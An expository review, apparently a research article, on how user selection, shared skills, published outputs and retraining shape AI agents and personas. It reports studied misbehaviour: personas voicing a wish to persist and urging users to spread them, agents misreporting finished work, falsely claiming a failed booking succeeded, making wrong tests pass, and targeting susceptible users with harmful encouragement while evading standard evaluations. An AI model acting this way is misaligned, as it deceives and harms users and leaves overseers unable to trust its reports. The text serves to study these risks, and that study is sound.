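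Edits can also introduce risks. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,264 forks (linked copies of a whole repository) of six popular skill collections. Only 6,516 showed any activity more than five minutes after creation. Wu and colleagues analysed 1,126 sets of edits from these active forks and found that 18.6 percent added security-sensitive content. Seddik found that most of the added lines replaced content of the same kind, so this figure overstates how much riskier the skills became.

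### What public collections contain

By July 2026, public GitHub repositories held at least 3.8 million skill files, half of them byte-for-byte copies of another file (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026, *GitSkills*). Copying is less common in ordinary projects. Gao and colleagues excluded collections and tutorials, and found that only 16 percent of the remaining skills in projects matched one in the registry. Seddik found that 64 percent of repositories with skills shared none with any other repository. Most projects that use skills seem to write their own, while a small number of sources supply most of the copies.

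In Seddik's statistical model, a repository's chance of becoming the source of the next bundle grows with the number of past copies raised to the power 1.64, so doubling the past copies makes it about three times as likely to be chosen, all else being equal. Most adoptions lead to no further copies. Luck must play a large part under these conditions, because whether a skill spreads can depend on whether one popular catalog happened to include it early.

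Downloads are more evenly spread. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two platforms for *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* and found that 57 percent of the complete listings had at least 100 downloads. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) started with 133,149 skills on skills.sh and kept 58,311 after applying filters that included a minimum of ten downloads a week. However, a download doesn't show that an agent used the skill or that the skill helped.

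### Whether popular skills work better

Users who can't test a skill may rely on its popularity, but marketplaces measure popularity differently. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that one large marketplace shows GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks or likes, while another shows download counts. Some marketplaces also publish quality scores. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) points out that these scores are based mainly on a skill's text and can't show whether the skill will work in a different project.

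Stars seem a particularly poor guide. In Seddik's data, they barely predicted which repositories others copied from, and ranking repositories by past copies identified four times as many later copies as ranking them by stars. *SkillsVote* (2026), which collected more than 1.68 million skills, concludes that stars are not a reliable sign that a skill is valid, original or ready to run. Stars may not attract users either. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) changed the star counts of software repositories in an experiment and found no impact on downloads.

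No published study seems to directly compare the popularity of skills with their measured benefit. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They chose 98 public programming skills with the help of a marketplace leaderboard, wrote ten tasks for each skill, and ran every task with and without it, using four combinations of model and agent software. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6 to 76.9 percent. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect.

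Some of the six significant results may be due to chance, because a test at the usual 5 percent threshold would flag about five of the 98 skills even if none had an effect. The largest gain, 17.7 percentage points, is probably real, because it appeared with all four combinations and on nine of the ten tasks. With only ten tasks per skill, the experiment could also have missed small benefits. Han and colleagues did not test whether skills near the top of the leaderboard outperformed lower-ranked ones, so their result shows only that being listed in a marketplace is weak evidence that a skill helps.

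A skill that really helped one user may not help another. When Han and colleagues ran the same model in different agent software, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting. Cheng and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and software, and on 37 percent of tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. A recommendation is therefore more useful if it comes from someone with a similar setup.

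The skill that seems most relevant doesn't always work best. Cheng and colleagues gave agents several published skills for the same task and ranked the skills by how relevant they seemed. In 23 percent of comparisons, a lower-ranked skill did better than the first choice. Reranking the skills by how well they supported the operations the task required raised the first choice's pass rate by 4 to 6 percentage points. Users could do something similar by checking what a skill tells the agent to do.

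### Sharing inside companies

Colleagues can ask each other questions and often use the same tools, which should make sharing within a company more reliable. But they can also share too much. *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, an essay by Pack on Salesforce's engineering blog, describes a stage of "Skills Proliferation" in which developers produce large numbers of skills, scripts and workflows. They share instructions that are untested, redundant, too specific or even harmful in a new context, and newcomers have to work out which are good.

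Pack doesn't regard this stage as a failure, because an organisation has to explore before it can standardise. Pack's remedy is to evaluate skills and promote those that pass. Salesforce developers who have written a set of tests for a skill can submit the skill to a shared collection, so that others know somebody has checked it. The company then selects skills by their test results as well as their authors' enthusiasm. Pack draws on personal experience and conversations with nearly a hundred developers, but gives no figures on how many skills were harmful or how much curation helped.

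Members of Anthropic's data infrastructure team also share workflows by holding sessions where they demonstrate them to each other. Colleagues can see how someone uses a workflow and ask when it fails, which they can't learn from a copied file. But people tend to demonstrate what works. Pack warns that developers new to agents often judge agents by their best moments, such as an impressive demo.

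Public collections could use similar curation. Seddik estimated that reviewing the 100 repositories most likely to become sources would have prevented 14.9 percent of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5 percent for the 100 repositories with the most stars. Even the best possible choice of 100 repositories would have prevented only about a quarter of them, because roughly half of these adoptions involved new skills.

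### Personas that promote their own spread

A skill usually affects how an agent does a job, and users decide for themselves whether to recommend it. A shared persona can also influence whether users share it. A persona is a character that a language model plays, and a short text is sometimes enough to evoke it in a new conversation. If the persona then encourages the user to post that text, that encouragement directly raises the last factor in the formula for R, so the text affects its own spread.

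The argument that sharing creates a selection pressure appeared in 2025, when some users were reporting chatbots that called themselves Nova and said they wanted to go on existing. These conversations were startling, so people discussed them widely. The discussions shaped what other users expected and could also enter the training data of later models. If an equally common persona, Stella, asked users to delete the conversation and never mention it, hardly anyone would hear about Stella, and later models would have little text about the persona to learn from.

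Public reports are difficult to interpret. In the same example, Nova would seem more common than Stella even if models produced both equally often and nothing carried over to later conversations. To show that selection is changing the personas, we would need evidence that posting about a persona makes it more frequent.

The most detailed evidence comes from an investigator who read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand in 2025. The investigator recorded 115 cases and estimated the total at between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Most had started with GPT-4o, and the number of cases jumped in April 2025. The personas often spoke of spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Many users later posted long manifestos, set up forums, or campaigned for AI rights.

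Some users also posted "seeds", short prompts meant to evoke a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", longer records meant to restore a particular persona. The investigator tried a few seeds on GPT-5, a newer model, and about half the attempts produced a persona of the same general kind. This is direct but informal evidence that personas can be passed on through text.

The evidence for selection is much weaker. The investigator found these users because they posted in public, so we can't tell from these cases how many personas encouraged posting and how many didn't. Few users published full conversations, and without them it is often unclear whether the persona or the user first suggested sharing. Nobody compared how far different seeds spread. The jump in April could have come from an update to GPT-4o or from ChatGPT's new memory of past chats, and neither explanation requires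 competition between texts.

Critics also disputed the word "parasitic". The investigator reserved it for personas that harmed their users, for example by reinforcing false beliefs, and thought that most cases qualified. Some readers thought this was unsupported, and others suggested that many users acted out of sincere, if perhaps misguided, concern for the AI. Users' motives matter for predicting which texts will spread, because appeals to sympathy and to self-importance would work on different people.

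### A test for selection among personas

A 2026 proposal extended the comparison with parasites and used it to make predictions. It treats the pattern of text as what reproduces and the persona as a symptom. On this view, a persona could express entirely kind intentions while the text that evokes it spreads in a way that harms its users, so we can't judge the danger by how friendly the persona seems.

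A parasite that needs its host for a long time does badly if it kills the host quickly, while one that spreads rapidly can do more harm and still succeed. If personas are under similar pressure, they should split into distinct types, such as ones that sustain long relationships with users and ones that spread quickly on a particular website. Under the proposal's test, finding that personas in late 2026 still have the same behaviour, imagery and target audience would be evidence against strong selection.

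As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the systematic comparison this test requires. The limited evidence available is mostly about the number of cases. When the original investigator rechecked the recorded cases in December 2025, only about half were still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety had the impression that posts of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. The evidence on uniformity is little more than anecdote. For example, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, signed a post with the alchemical symbol for fire, which many of the 2025 personas had used.

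The decline began around August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. This timing suggests that the weights of one model did more to produce the personas than any gradual improvement of the texts. The decline also makes the test less informative, because a small and shrinking population goes through fewer rounds of copying. Personas might therefore look much the same in late 2026 even if selection were acting on them.

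### Deliberate revision and blind selection

Another objection is that selection may explain little because users and models revise these texts on purpose. Viral mutations aren't planned, but a user can ask a model to make a prompt more persuasive and get a better version in seconds. If most changes are made this way, we would learn more from studying what the revisions are meant to achieve than from comparing which texts survive.

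Defenders of the selection view reply that selection and deliberate revision can work together. People improved methods of preparing food over many generations by keeping whatever seemed to succeed, without knowing why it worked. Similarly, users may revise prompts deliberately but have little idea which revisions others will adopt.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates the two effects. Let z be 1 if a text has some feature and 0 if not, w the number of copies that people make of it, and Δz the average change in the feature between the text and its copies. If w̄ is the average of w, the change in the share of texts with the feature is

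Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is selection, which is positive when users copy texts with the feature more often. The second is revision during copying. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts include a line asking readers to repost the prompt, and users copy each of these three times and each of the others once. Selection alone would raise the share with the line from 20 percent of the original prompts to 42.9 percent of the copies. If users then delete the line from a quarter of the copies that have it, the share falls to 32.1 percent, so selection added 22.9 percentage points and revision removed 10.7.

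Nobody has measured these two terms for personas, but Seddik measured something similar for skills. Modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. The owners' own edits added and removed capabilities about equally often, and the gain came from owners switching to a different version of the skill. In this case, choosing among existing versions changed the population more than the owners' revisions did. However, someone wrote the chosen version on purpose, and owners may have switched to it for unrelated reasons.

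### Training on the outputs users publish

Shared outputs can also influence agents when they are used to train later models. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the pictures that users enlarged. A model trained on it would learn from users' choices even though its training data included no ratings or rejected pictures.

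Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this process leads. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a score for how much she likes it. The next model trains on the picks. If K is very large, the probability of each output changes from p(x) to

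p′(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's outputs. This has the same form as the equation for one round of selection at the start, with e^r as the keep rate.

For example, suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are flattering and users score them 0.2 higher than the rest. After one round, their share rises to 10.9 percent if users choose between two answers, 11.4 percent if they choose among four, and 11.9 percent if they choose among very many. The growth compounds each round, as it did for the inherited configurations that skipped a safety check.

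Ferbach and colleagues proved that, if each model trains only on picks from the previous model's outputs, the average of e^r rises until it reaches the highest value available at the start. The model then produces only outputs with the top score. For very large K, they showed that t rounds of this process are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a penalty for departing from the original model that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Publishing favourites can therefore have the same effect as rating answers, even if no company sets out to train on preferences.

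The proof makes the strong assumptions that all users share the same fixed preferences, each model reproduces its training data perfectly, and no fresh data enters training. Disagreement among users would complicate the result. If training also includes data from a fixed reference source, such as real photographs, the preferred outputs still become more common, but the model doesn't necessarily collapse. It is guaranteed to stay close to the reference data only when users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs they choose among (so less than a quarter for four outputs).

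Experiments with small pictures in ten categories illustrated both results. When a simulated user preferred aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the simulated user preferred pictures that a classifier could label confidently, regardless of category. The categories still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Mixing in real pictures kept the categories roughly balanced while the average score still rose.

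Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) allowed some choices to be malicious and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes shift towards whatever the model produces. If one kind of output starts common enough and users' tastes already lean strongly towards it, each reinforces the other until the model produces nothing else. Which kind of output takes over can therefore depend on the starting point, but with enough reference data the system settles at the same point wherever it starts.

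These experiments used small image and text generators, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is for agents. Companies that train large models combine material from many sources, filter it and add further training, and a new generation of models takes months rather than minutes to produce. Code may be the most important route for agents, because developers publish much of the agent-written code they keep.

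People also publish outputs for reasons other than approval, such as finding them funny or alarming. To the extent that later models learn from what people publish, r measures how likely an output is to be published, which can differ from how useful it is. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became famous in 2023 for disturbing conversations, and users have since evoked it in Meta's Llama models. The persona could reach those models through published text even if few people wanted it as an assistant.

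## How far different users select in the same direction

The proof about published favourites assumes that all users have the same fixed preferences. Real users disagree about what good work looks like, so their choices may partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on why users disagree and whether their choices feed into something shared, such as a model's weights or a popular skill.

### What disagreement does to the average

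In the earlier example, users kept configurations that skip a slow safety check 60 percent of the time and others 50 percent of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points. Now suppose that only 55 percent of users have this preference, and that the other 45 percent have the opposite one, equally strongly. The average gap is

0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 percentage point

which is a tenth of a single user's. If everybody draws on the same pool of configurations, the share that skips the check grows from 10 to only about 14 percent in twenty rounds, instead of to 81 percent.

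A preference that all users share doesn't cancel out in the average. If everyone keeps runs with a confident closing summary 2 points more often than other runs, the average gap is also 2 points. That is twice the average gap for the safety check, even though individual users care much more about the check and might not notice that they prefer confident summaries.

Opposite preferences cancel out only when users draw from a common pool. If users keep their configurations private, after the same twenty rounds the ones that skip the check make up 81 percent of the configurations held by users who like them and 0.3 percent of those held by users who don't. The average over all users is about 45 percent, compared with 14 percent in the common pool. Instruction files and memories are often private, so users' agents can change a great deal even when the users' preferences nearly balance.

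Small groups can also differ from the population by chance. In roughly three in ten random teams of 25 people, most members would dislike the configuration that most users like. A collection of skills shared within one company might therefore develop in the opposite direction from a public one.

One reason users' choices can differ is random error. If a user makes the wrong decision by accident a fifth of the time, her gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. This slows selection but doesn't change its direction, and over many users the accidents average out. Errors that most users make in the same direction, such as overlooking a hidden fault, don't average out and have the same effect as a shared preference.

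When users have lasting differences in taste or expertise, their effects on selection cancel only to the extent that the opposing groups balance. Strict and lenient users, however, can favour the same trait equally. For example, a strict user might keep 30 percent of runs with the trait and 25 percent of runs without it, while a lenient user keeps 90 percent and 75 percent. Both are 1.2 times as likely to keep a run if it has the trait.

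The same developer may also want different things from different tasks, such as exhaustive tests for a payment system and none for a script she will use once. If one instruction applies to all her work, these preferences offset each other, and the more common kind of task has more influence. If the agent can tell the tasks apart, it can develop a different habit for each, and the preferences don't offset each other.

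### How closely people agree about model answers

People often disagree about which answer is better. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who compared the same arguments agreed on which was more persuasive only 56 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 percent. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, about 67 percent would prefer one argument and 33 percent the other, since 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56. Average selection toward the preferred argument would then be about a third as strong as if everyone agreed.

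Weak agreement between individuals is compatible with a clear average. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated a model's answers, and the average correlation between two experts was only 0.158. A standard formula estimates how strongly the averages of two separate groups of n such raters would correlate, where r is the correlation between individuals:

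nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For groups of 16 this gives 0.75, and for groups of 1,000 it gives 0.995. A provider with thousands of ratings could therefore measure a common preference very precisely, even if any two users seemed to have little in common. The experts may also have disagreed less than their correlation suggests, because some scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate.

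A model can track the common preference better than most individuals do. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group average more strongly than those of 29 out of 36 participants. The paper suggests this may be because training on many people's preferences removes individual quirks.

People seem to disagree most when the options are close. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared each pair of replies to people with dementia. The raters agreed less when the replies were similar in quality, and their written reasons showed different priorities. As agents improve and more of their attempts are acceptable, more of user selection may therefore depend on taste. But people judged text in all four studies, and developers choosing between working programs may agree more.

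### How developers differ

Baumann and colleagues sorted the users in the SWE-chat coding sessions into types. Expert nitpickers have a stable goal and correct details in the agent's work. Vague requesters give broad instructions and leave many decisions to the agent. Mind changers revise the goal partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in vibe coding sessions, where they made up 36.7 percent. Mind changers made up 4.6 percent of vibe coding sessions and 8.0 percent of other sessions.

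These types probably select for different things. A nitpicker reacts to how the agent carried out the task, while a vague requester mostly accepts or rejects the result. When a mind changer throws work away, that is weak evidence against the agent, because the work may have matched the original request.

Users only partly keep to one type. On average, 74.5 percent of a user's sessions were of that user's most frequent type. But 22 percent of users contributed only one session, so they score 100 percent automatically. If the average includes them, the figure for everyone else is about 67 percent. Labelling errors could make users look less consistent than they are, since two human annotators chose the same type for only 79 percent of test sessions.

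The same two annotators scored the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100. Their rankings were quite similar, with a correlation of 0.76, but their agreement was only 0.50 on a measure that also counts differences in the scores themselves. They seem to have agreed more about which sessions went better than about how well each one went. Differences in strictness may explain this result too.

Users pushed back about equally often in all coding modes, but the rate varied greatly by topic. It reached 74 percent for work on user interfaces, compared with about 46 percent overall. Flaws in an interface are easy to see, and people's tastes in design differ, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether users were pushing in the same direction. In another quarter of sessions, users wrote all the committed code themselves, so they kept none of the agent's code, although they may have used its explanations.

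Users' expertise affects which work they keep. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model estimated each user's expertise at the task and whether the session succeeded. Novices' sessions had verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for other users. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors.

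Work that people keep therefore overrepresents users who know their subject. This may make selection somewhat more careful, but the differences above the intermediate level of expertise were modest. Occupation also mattered little. Among sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all had success rates within seven percentage points of software professionals'. The measures of expertise and success are not fully independent, though, because the model inferred both from the same transcripts.

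Most users leave similar decisions to the agent. Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Users may therefore rarely oppose an agent's working habits directly, and will mostly select among them through their effect on the result.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to stop checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Some of the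 difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

### What developers object to

Despite these differences, developers object to many of the same failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and human reviewers confirmed 93 percent of a sample. The table shows how often the main kinds of failure occurred in these episodes, and one episode can involve several kinds.

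| What the agent did | In a code editor | At the command line |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 28% | 24% |
| Wrote faulty code | 23% | 8% |
| Misreported its own work | 20% | 27% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 12% | 8% |

Both groups objected most often when the agent broke their instructions, but the instructions differed. Some developers had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, while others had told it to mark tasks as done only after they approved. If a provider pooled these reactions, developers' preferences about asking for confirmation would partly cancel out, but their shared preference for an agent that follows instructions would remain.

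Only 9 percent of episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91 percent of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 6 percent, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3 percent. Developers who quietly fixed or discarded the work don't appear in the data. Tang and colleagues note that this omission probably hides small coding errors more than broken instructions, because a developer can easily repair a small error in the editor.

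Failures also clustered by project. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after a session with none. A demanding developer, a difficult project or a poor instruction file could each produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, the pattern shows that the pressure on agents differs persistently between projects, so pooled figures may describe few individual projects well.

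### What users seem to share

Some influences on feedback come from being a user and have little to do with personal taste. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people may reward answers that support their views, often give feedback before the long-term effects are known, and can't see everything the system does.

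Claude users gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or judgments, which is consistent with users liking agreement. The strength of this preference probably varies between settings. The developers in the previous table often wanted the agent to obey them, but they also complained when it told them that broken work was finished.

Users can favour work that looks finished even if none of them wants false reports. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, an assistant's booking tool failed while it was trying to book a trip. The simulated user could not see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned it. After training on this feedback, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Whatever their tastes, users who judge only by the message will reward such a claim until they discover that it is false.

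Real developers catch some false reports. Misreporting appeared in 23 percent of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, and its share grew over time even as failures overall became less common. One explanation they suggest is that training rewards working code and apparent completion more reliably than honest reporting. The trend doesn't establish this, because the models, tools and mix of users all changed over the same period.

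Most users probably prefer faster results, but there is less evidence for this. In SWE-chat, vibe coding took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 minutes for sessions where the human and agent both wrote code. Vibe coding's share of sessions still rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent within eight months, so speed per line isn't all that matters to these developers. However, the speed comparison leaves out time people spent writing code outside the session, and the tasks may have differed.

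### When copies face one judgment or many

Whether selection preserves a minority behaviour depends on whether users judge together or separately. Brennan and colleagues' model shows why. In each generation, the environment rewards all copies of an agent for the same action, either finishing the task or following a rule of conduct. Each copy that took that action produces m new copies, and the others produce none.

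Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations. A copy that always chooses the task has the best individual chance of success, at 80 percent. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

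log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The lineage grows fastest at f = 0.8, when 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. Like a diversified investment, the mixture limits losses. Even a lineage with a 90/10 mixture would fall behind the 80/20 lineage by a factor of about 85 in 100 generations, because it loses so many copies whenever conduct wins.

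Separate users often break the assumption of a shared reward. If each customer judges only the copy she uses, one customer's rejection removes one copy, and the lineage no longer needs protection against a single bad generation. With many independent customers, 80 percent of whom reward the task, the lineage grows in each generation by a factor of

m × [0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)]

The growth factor is highest when every copy chooses the task, at 0.8m, compared with 0.68m for the 80/20 mixture. In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues work out cases in between, where all copies sometimes face the same judgment and sometimes face separate ones.

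| How often all copies face the same judgment | Best share of copies choosing the task | Growth lost per generation by staying at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | None |
| Half the time | 88% | 2% |
| One time in ten | 97% | 10% |
| Never | 100% | 15% |

So a fifth of users who want the agent to follow a rule may do less to preserve that behaviour than a single judge who insists on the rule a fifth of the time, because the majority outweighs those users in every generation. Leniency has a similar effect. If copies that break the rule still leave at least 20 percent of their usual offspring when judgment favours conduct over the task, always choosing the task is best, even when all copies face the same judgment.

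Real agents face both kinds of judgment. A provider's release test or a platform's ban applies to many copies at once, while customers mostly judge their own agents. The model also assumes that a copy's next judge is chosen at random. If a configuration instead stays with one user who always insists on the rule, the rule can survive in that configuration, as it would in the private configurations described earlier.

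Brennan and colleagues tested only small neural networks and say it is unknown whether language models respond to selection in this way. The behaviour that grows fastest also need not replace all others. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the 512 simulated users copied successful peers but occasionally tried new options. They ended up with a fluctuating mixture of models and attitudes rather than converging on one combination.

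### Agents that can tell users apart

Opposite preferences cancel only if the agent treats the users alike. Suppose a manipulative answer gets one extra point from 2 percent of users and loses one point with everyone else. An agent that gives this answer to all users changes its average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, so training discourages this behavior. An agent that gives it only to the 2 percent raises its average reward by 0.02 points, a small gain that no other user's feedback offsets.

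Williams and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated therapy setting in 2024. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users over several rounds of conversation and training. Susceptible users gave positive feedback when the model supported harmful wishes, such as using drugs again, while other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to act appropriately with the rest.

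The model recognised susceptible users from background information in the conversation. In the main experiment, that information described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist, which made them easy to recognise, but the result also held without such explicit descriptions. In everyday use, a memory of past conversations could provide similar clues. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them and can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share.

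Averages would hide most of this behaviour. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with susceptible users. By contrast, the flattery in the GPT-4o update was easy to notice because so many users received it.

The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding general safety data improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking simulation it led the assistant to stop lying about failed bookings and instead try to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

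This is evidence that ordinary training on feedback can lead to targeting, but it doesn't show how common targeting is. The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated feedback, and real susceptible users may be less consistent. The models are also old and small, although the researchers saw harmful behaviour emerge in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The later study of rated Claude conversations used real feedback, but it didn't test whether training on the ratings would lead a model to target particular users.

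An agent that can tell users apart can give short answers to people who like them and long answers to others, which serves both groups better than a compromise length. But the same ability means that a small group's mistakes can shape how the agent treats that group.

### Groups that filter one after another

The provider also selects, and its preferences may differ from users' preferences. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company and a public that take turns filtering an AI model's outputs. The company picks outputs it likes and trains the next model on them. The public then picks from the new model's outputs, and the company makes its next selection from data that includes the public's choices.

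If both groups have the same favourite outputs, the model soon produces nothing else. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive, because an output has to get through both groups' filters repeatedly. Disagreement in this setup therefore doesn't preserve variety.

If the company and the public have no favourites in common, the company's preferences determine which outputs remain, and the public chooses among them. Falahati and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-2, an early language model, in an experiment where the company preferred shorter sentences than the public did. Average sentence length first moved into the company's preferred range, then rose slightly within it, to about four words.

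The company's advantage depends on the order of the steps, because its choices train the next model directly while the public's choices only add to the data. If the two filters had equal influence, the earlier formula for choosing among very many outputs would multiply each output's probability by e raised to the sum of its two scores, so the output with the highest total would win. Suppose a short answer scores 1 with the company and 0 with the public, a long answer scores 0 with the company and 1 with the public, and a medium answer scores 0.7 with both. The medium answer would win with a total of 1.4, although it is neither group's favourite. If the company were in control, the short answer would win.

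Real providers have some of this advantage, because they decide which models to release and how much weight to give to user feedback. But the model leaves out their need to keep customers, who can switch to a competitor. It also treats the public as one group with fixed preferences, so it can't represent disagreements among users.

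## Whether selection reaches goals or only visible results

Companies and users can filter an agent's work only by what they observe. They cannot see the agent's goals directly, so a goal affects what they keep only if it changes what they see or tends to occur with something they see.

Suppose that an agent with goal g produces a run that looks like o with probability P(o | g), and that the user keeps runs that look like o with probability a(o). The keep rate for that goal is

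k(g) = Σ P(o | g) · a(o)

where the sum covers everything the user might observe. The goal appears only in the first factor. Two goals that lead to the same observations equally often therefore have the same keep rate, however different they are, and selection will never favour one over the other.

Two different goals rarely lead to the same behavior on every task, but some come close. Suppose agent W aims to make programs work and agent T aims to make tests pass. When the tests are correct, both agents do the same things, and users keep 80 percent of their runs. In 2 percent of tasks, the tests are wrong. T makes them pass anyway, and users still keep 80 percent of its runs on those tasks. W reports the problem and leaves the tests failing, and users keep only 50 percent. Over all tasks, T's keep rate is 80 percent and W's is 79.4 percent. The odds of T against W grow by a factor of only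 1.0076 per round, so they take about 146 rounds to triple, even with perfect inheritance. Over any realistic period, which goal is more common would depend mostly on how common each was at the start.

### Selection of a goal and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) discusses a filter with round holes and a batch of marbles in which all the round ones are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles get through, but the filter sorts by shape, so there is selection of red marbles and selection for round ones. In biology, there is selection of a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it, and selection for the trait when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

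Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gives the example of hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise. The two traits spread together, although only the pumping helped. Similarly, a useless or even harmful gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking.

Goals could spread among agents in both ways. If a goal of winning approval leads an agent to write clearer summaries, and users keep more of its runs because of them, the users are selecting for that goal without knowing about it. A goal can also spread by hitchhiking. A popular skill for building web pages might contain a line telling the agent to finish as quickly as possible. Users keep the skill because the pages look good, and the line spreads with it until somebody deletes it. In both cases, the goal spreads only if something carries it into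 later runs.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there can't be selection for one and not the other, because natural selection has no mind with which to tell them apart. Sober replied that "selection for" is an ordinary causal claim, which experiments can test. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that serving whisky and ice separately would show which one makes people tipsy. Geneticists run a similar test when they disable one of two linked genes.

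This test is unusually easy with instruction files, because a researcher can delete the line about speed, leave the rest of the skill unchanged, and see whether users still keep as many runs. It is much harder when the goal is in the model's weights, because no single line contains it.

### How a less reliable agent can spread

Selection can favour an agent that does worse work if the work looks better. Suppose disposition A finishes the task in 70 percent of runs and visibly fails in the rest. Disposition B finishes it in only 50 percent but appears to finish it in 85 percent. Users who check closely keep only finished work, and everyone else keeps whatever appears finished. If c is the share of checks that are close, the keep rates are

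k(A) = 0.70

k(B) = 0.50c + 0.85(1 − c) = 0.85 − 0.35c

B has the higher keep rate when c is below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

| Share of checks that are close | A's keep rate | B's keep rate | B's odds against A after ten rounds, if fully inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 85% | 7 times as high |
| 20% | 70% | 78% | 3 times as high |
| 43% | 70% | 70% | Unchanged |
| 60% | 70% | 64% | 0.4 times as high |
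| 100% | 70% | 50% | 0.03 times as high |

When users check closely 20 percent of the time, B's odds grow by a factor of 1.11 per round. If B starts in 10 percent of configurations, it is in about 25 percent after ten rounds. Without inheritance, the gain doesn't build up from round to round. B's success hurts users, because 36 percent of the B runs they keep are unfinished, while all the A runs they keep are finished.

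Closer checking would help, and so would improving the honest agent, A. If A finished 80 percent of its tasks instead of 70 percent, B would have the advantage only when fewer than 14 percent of checks were close.

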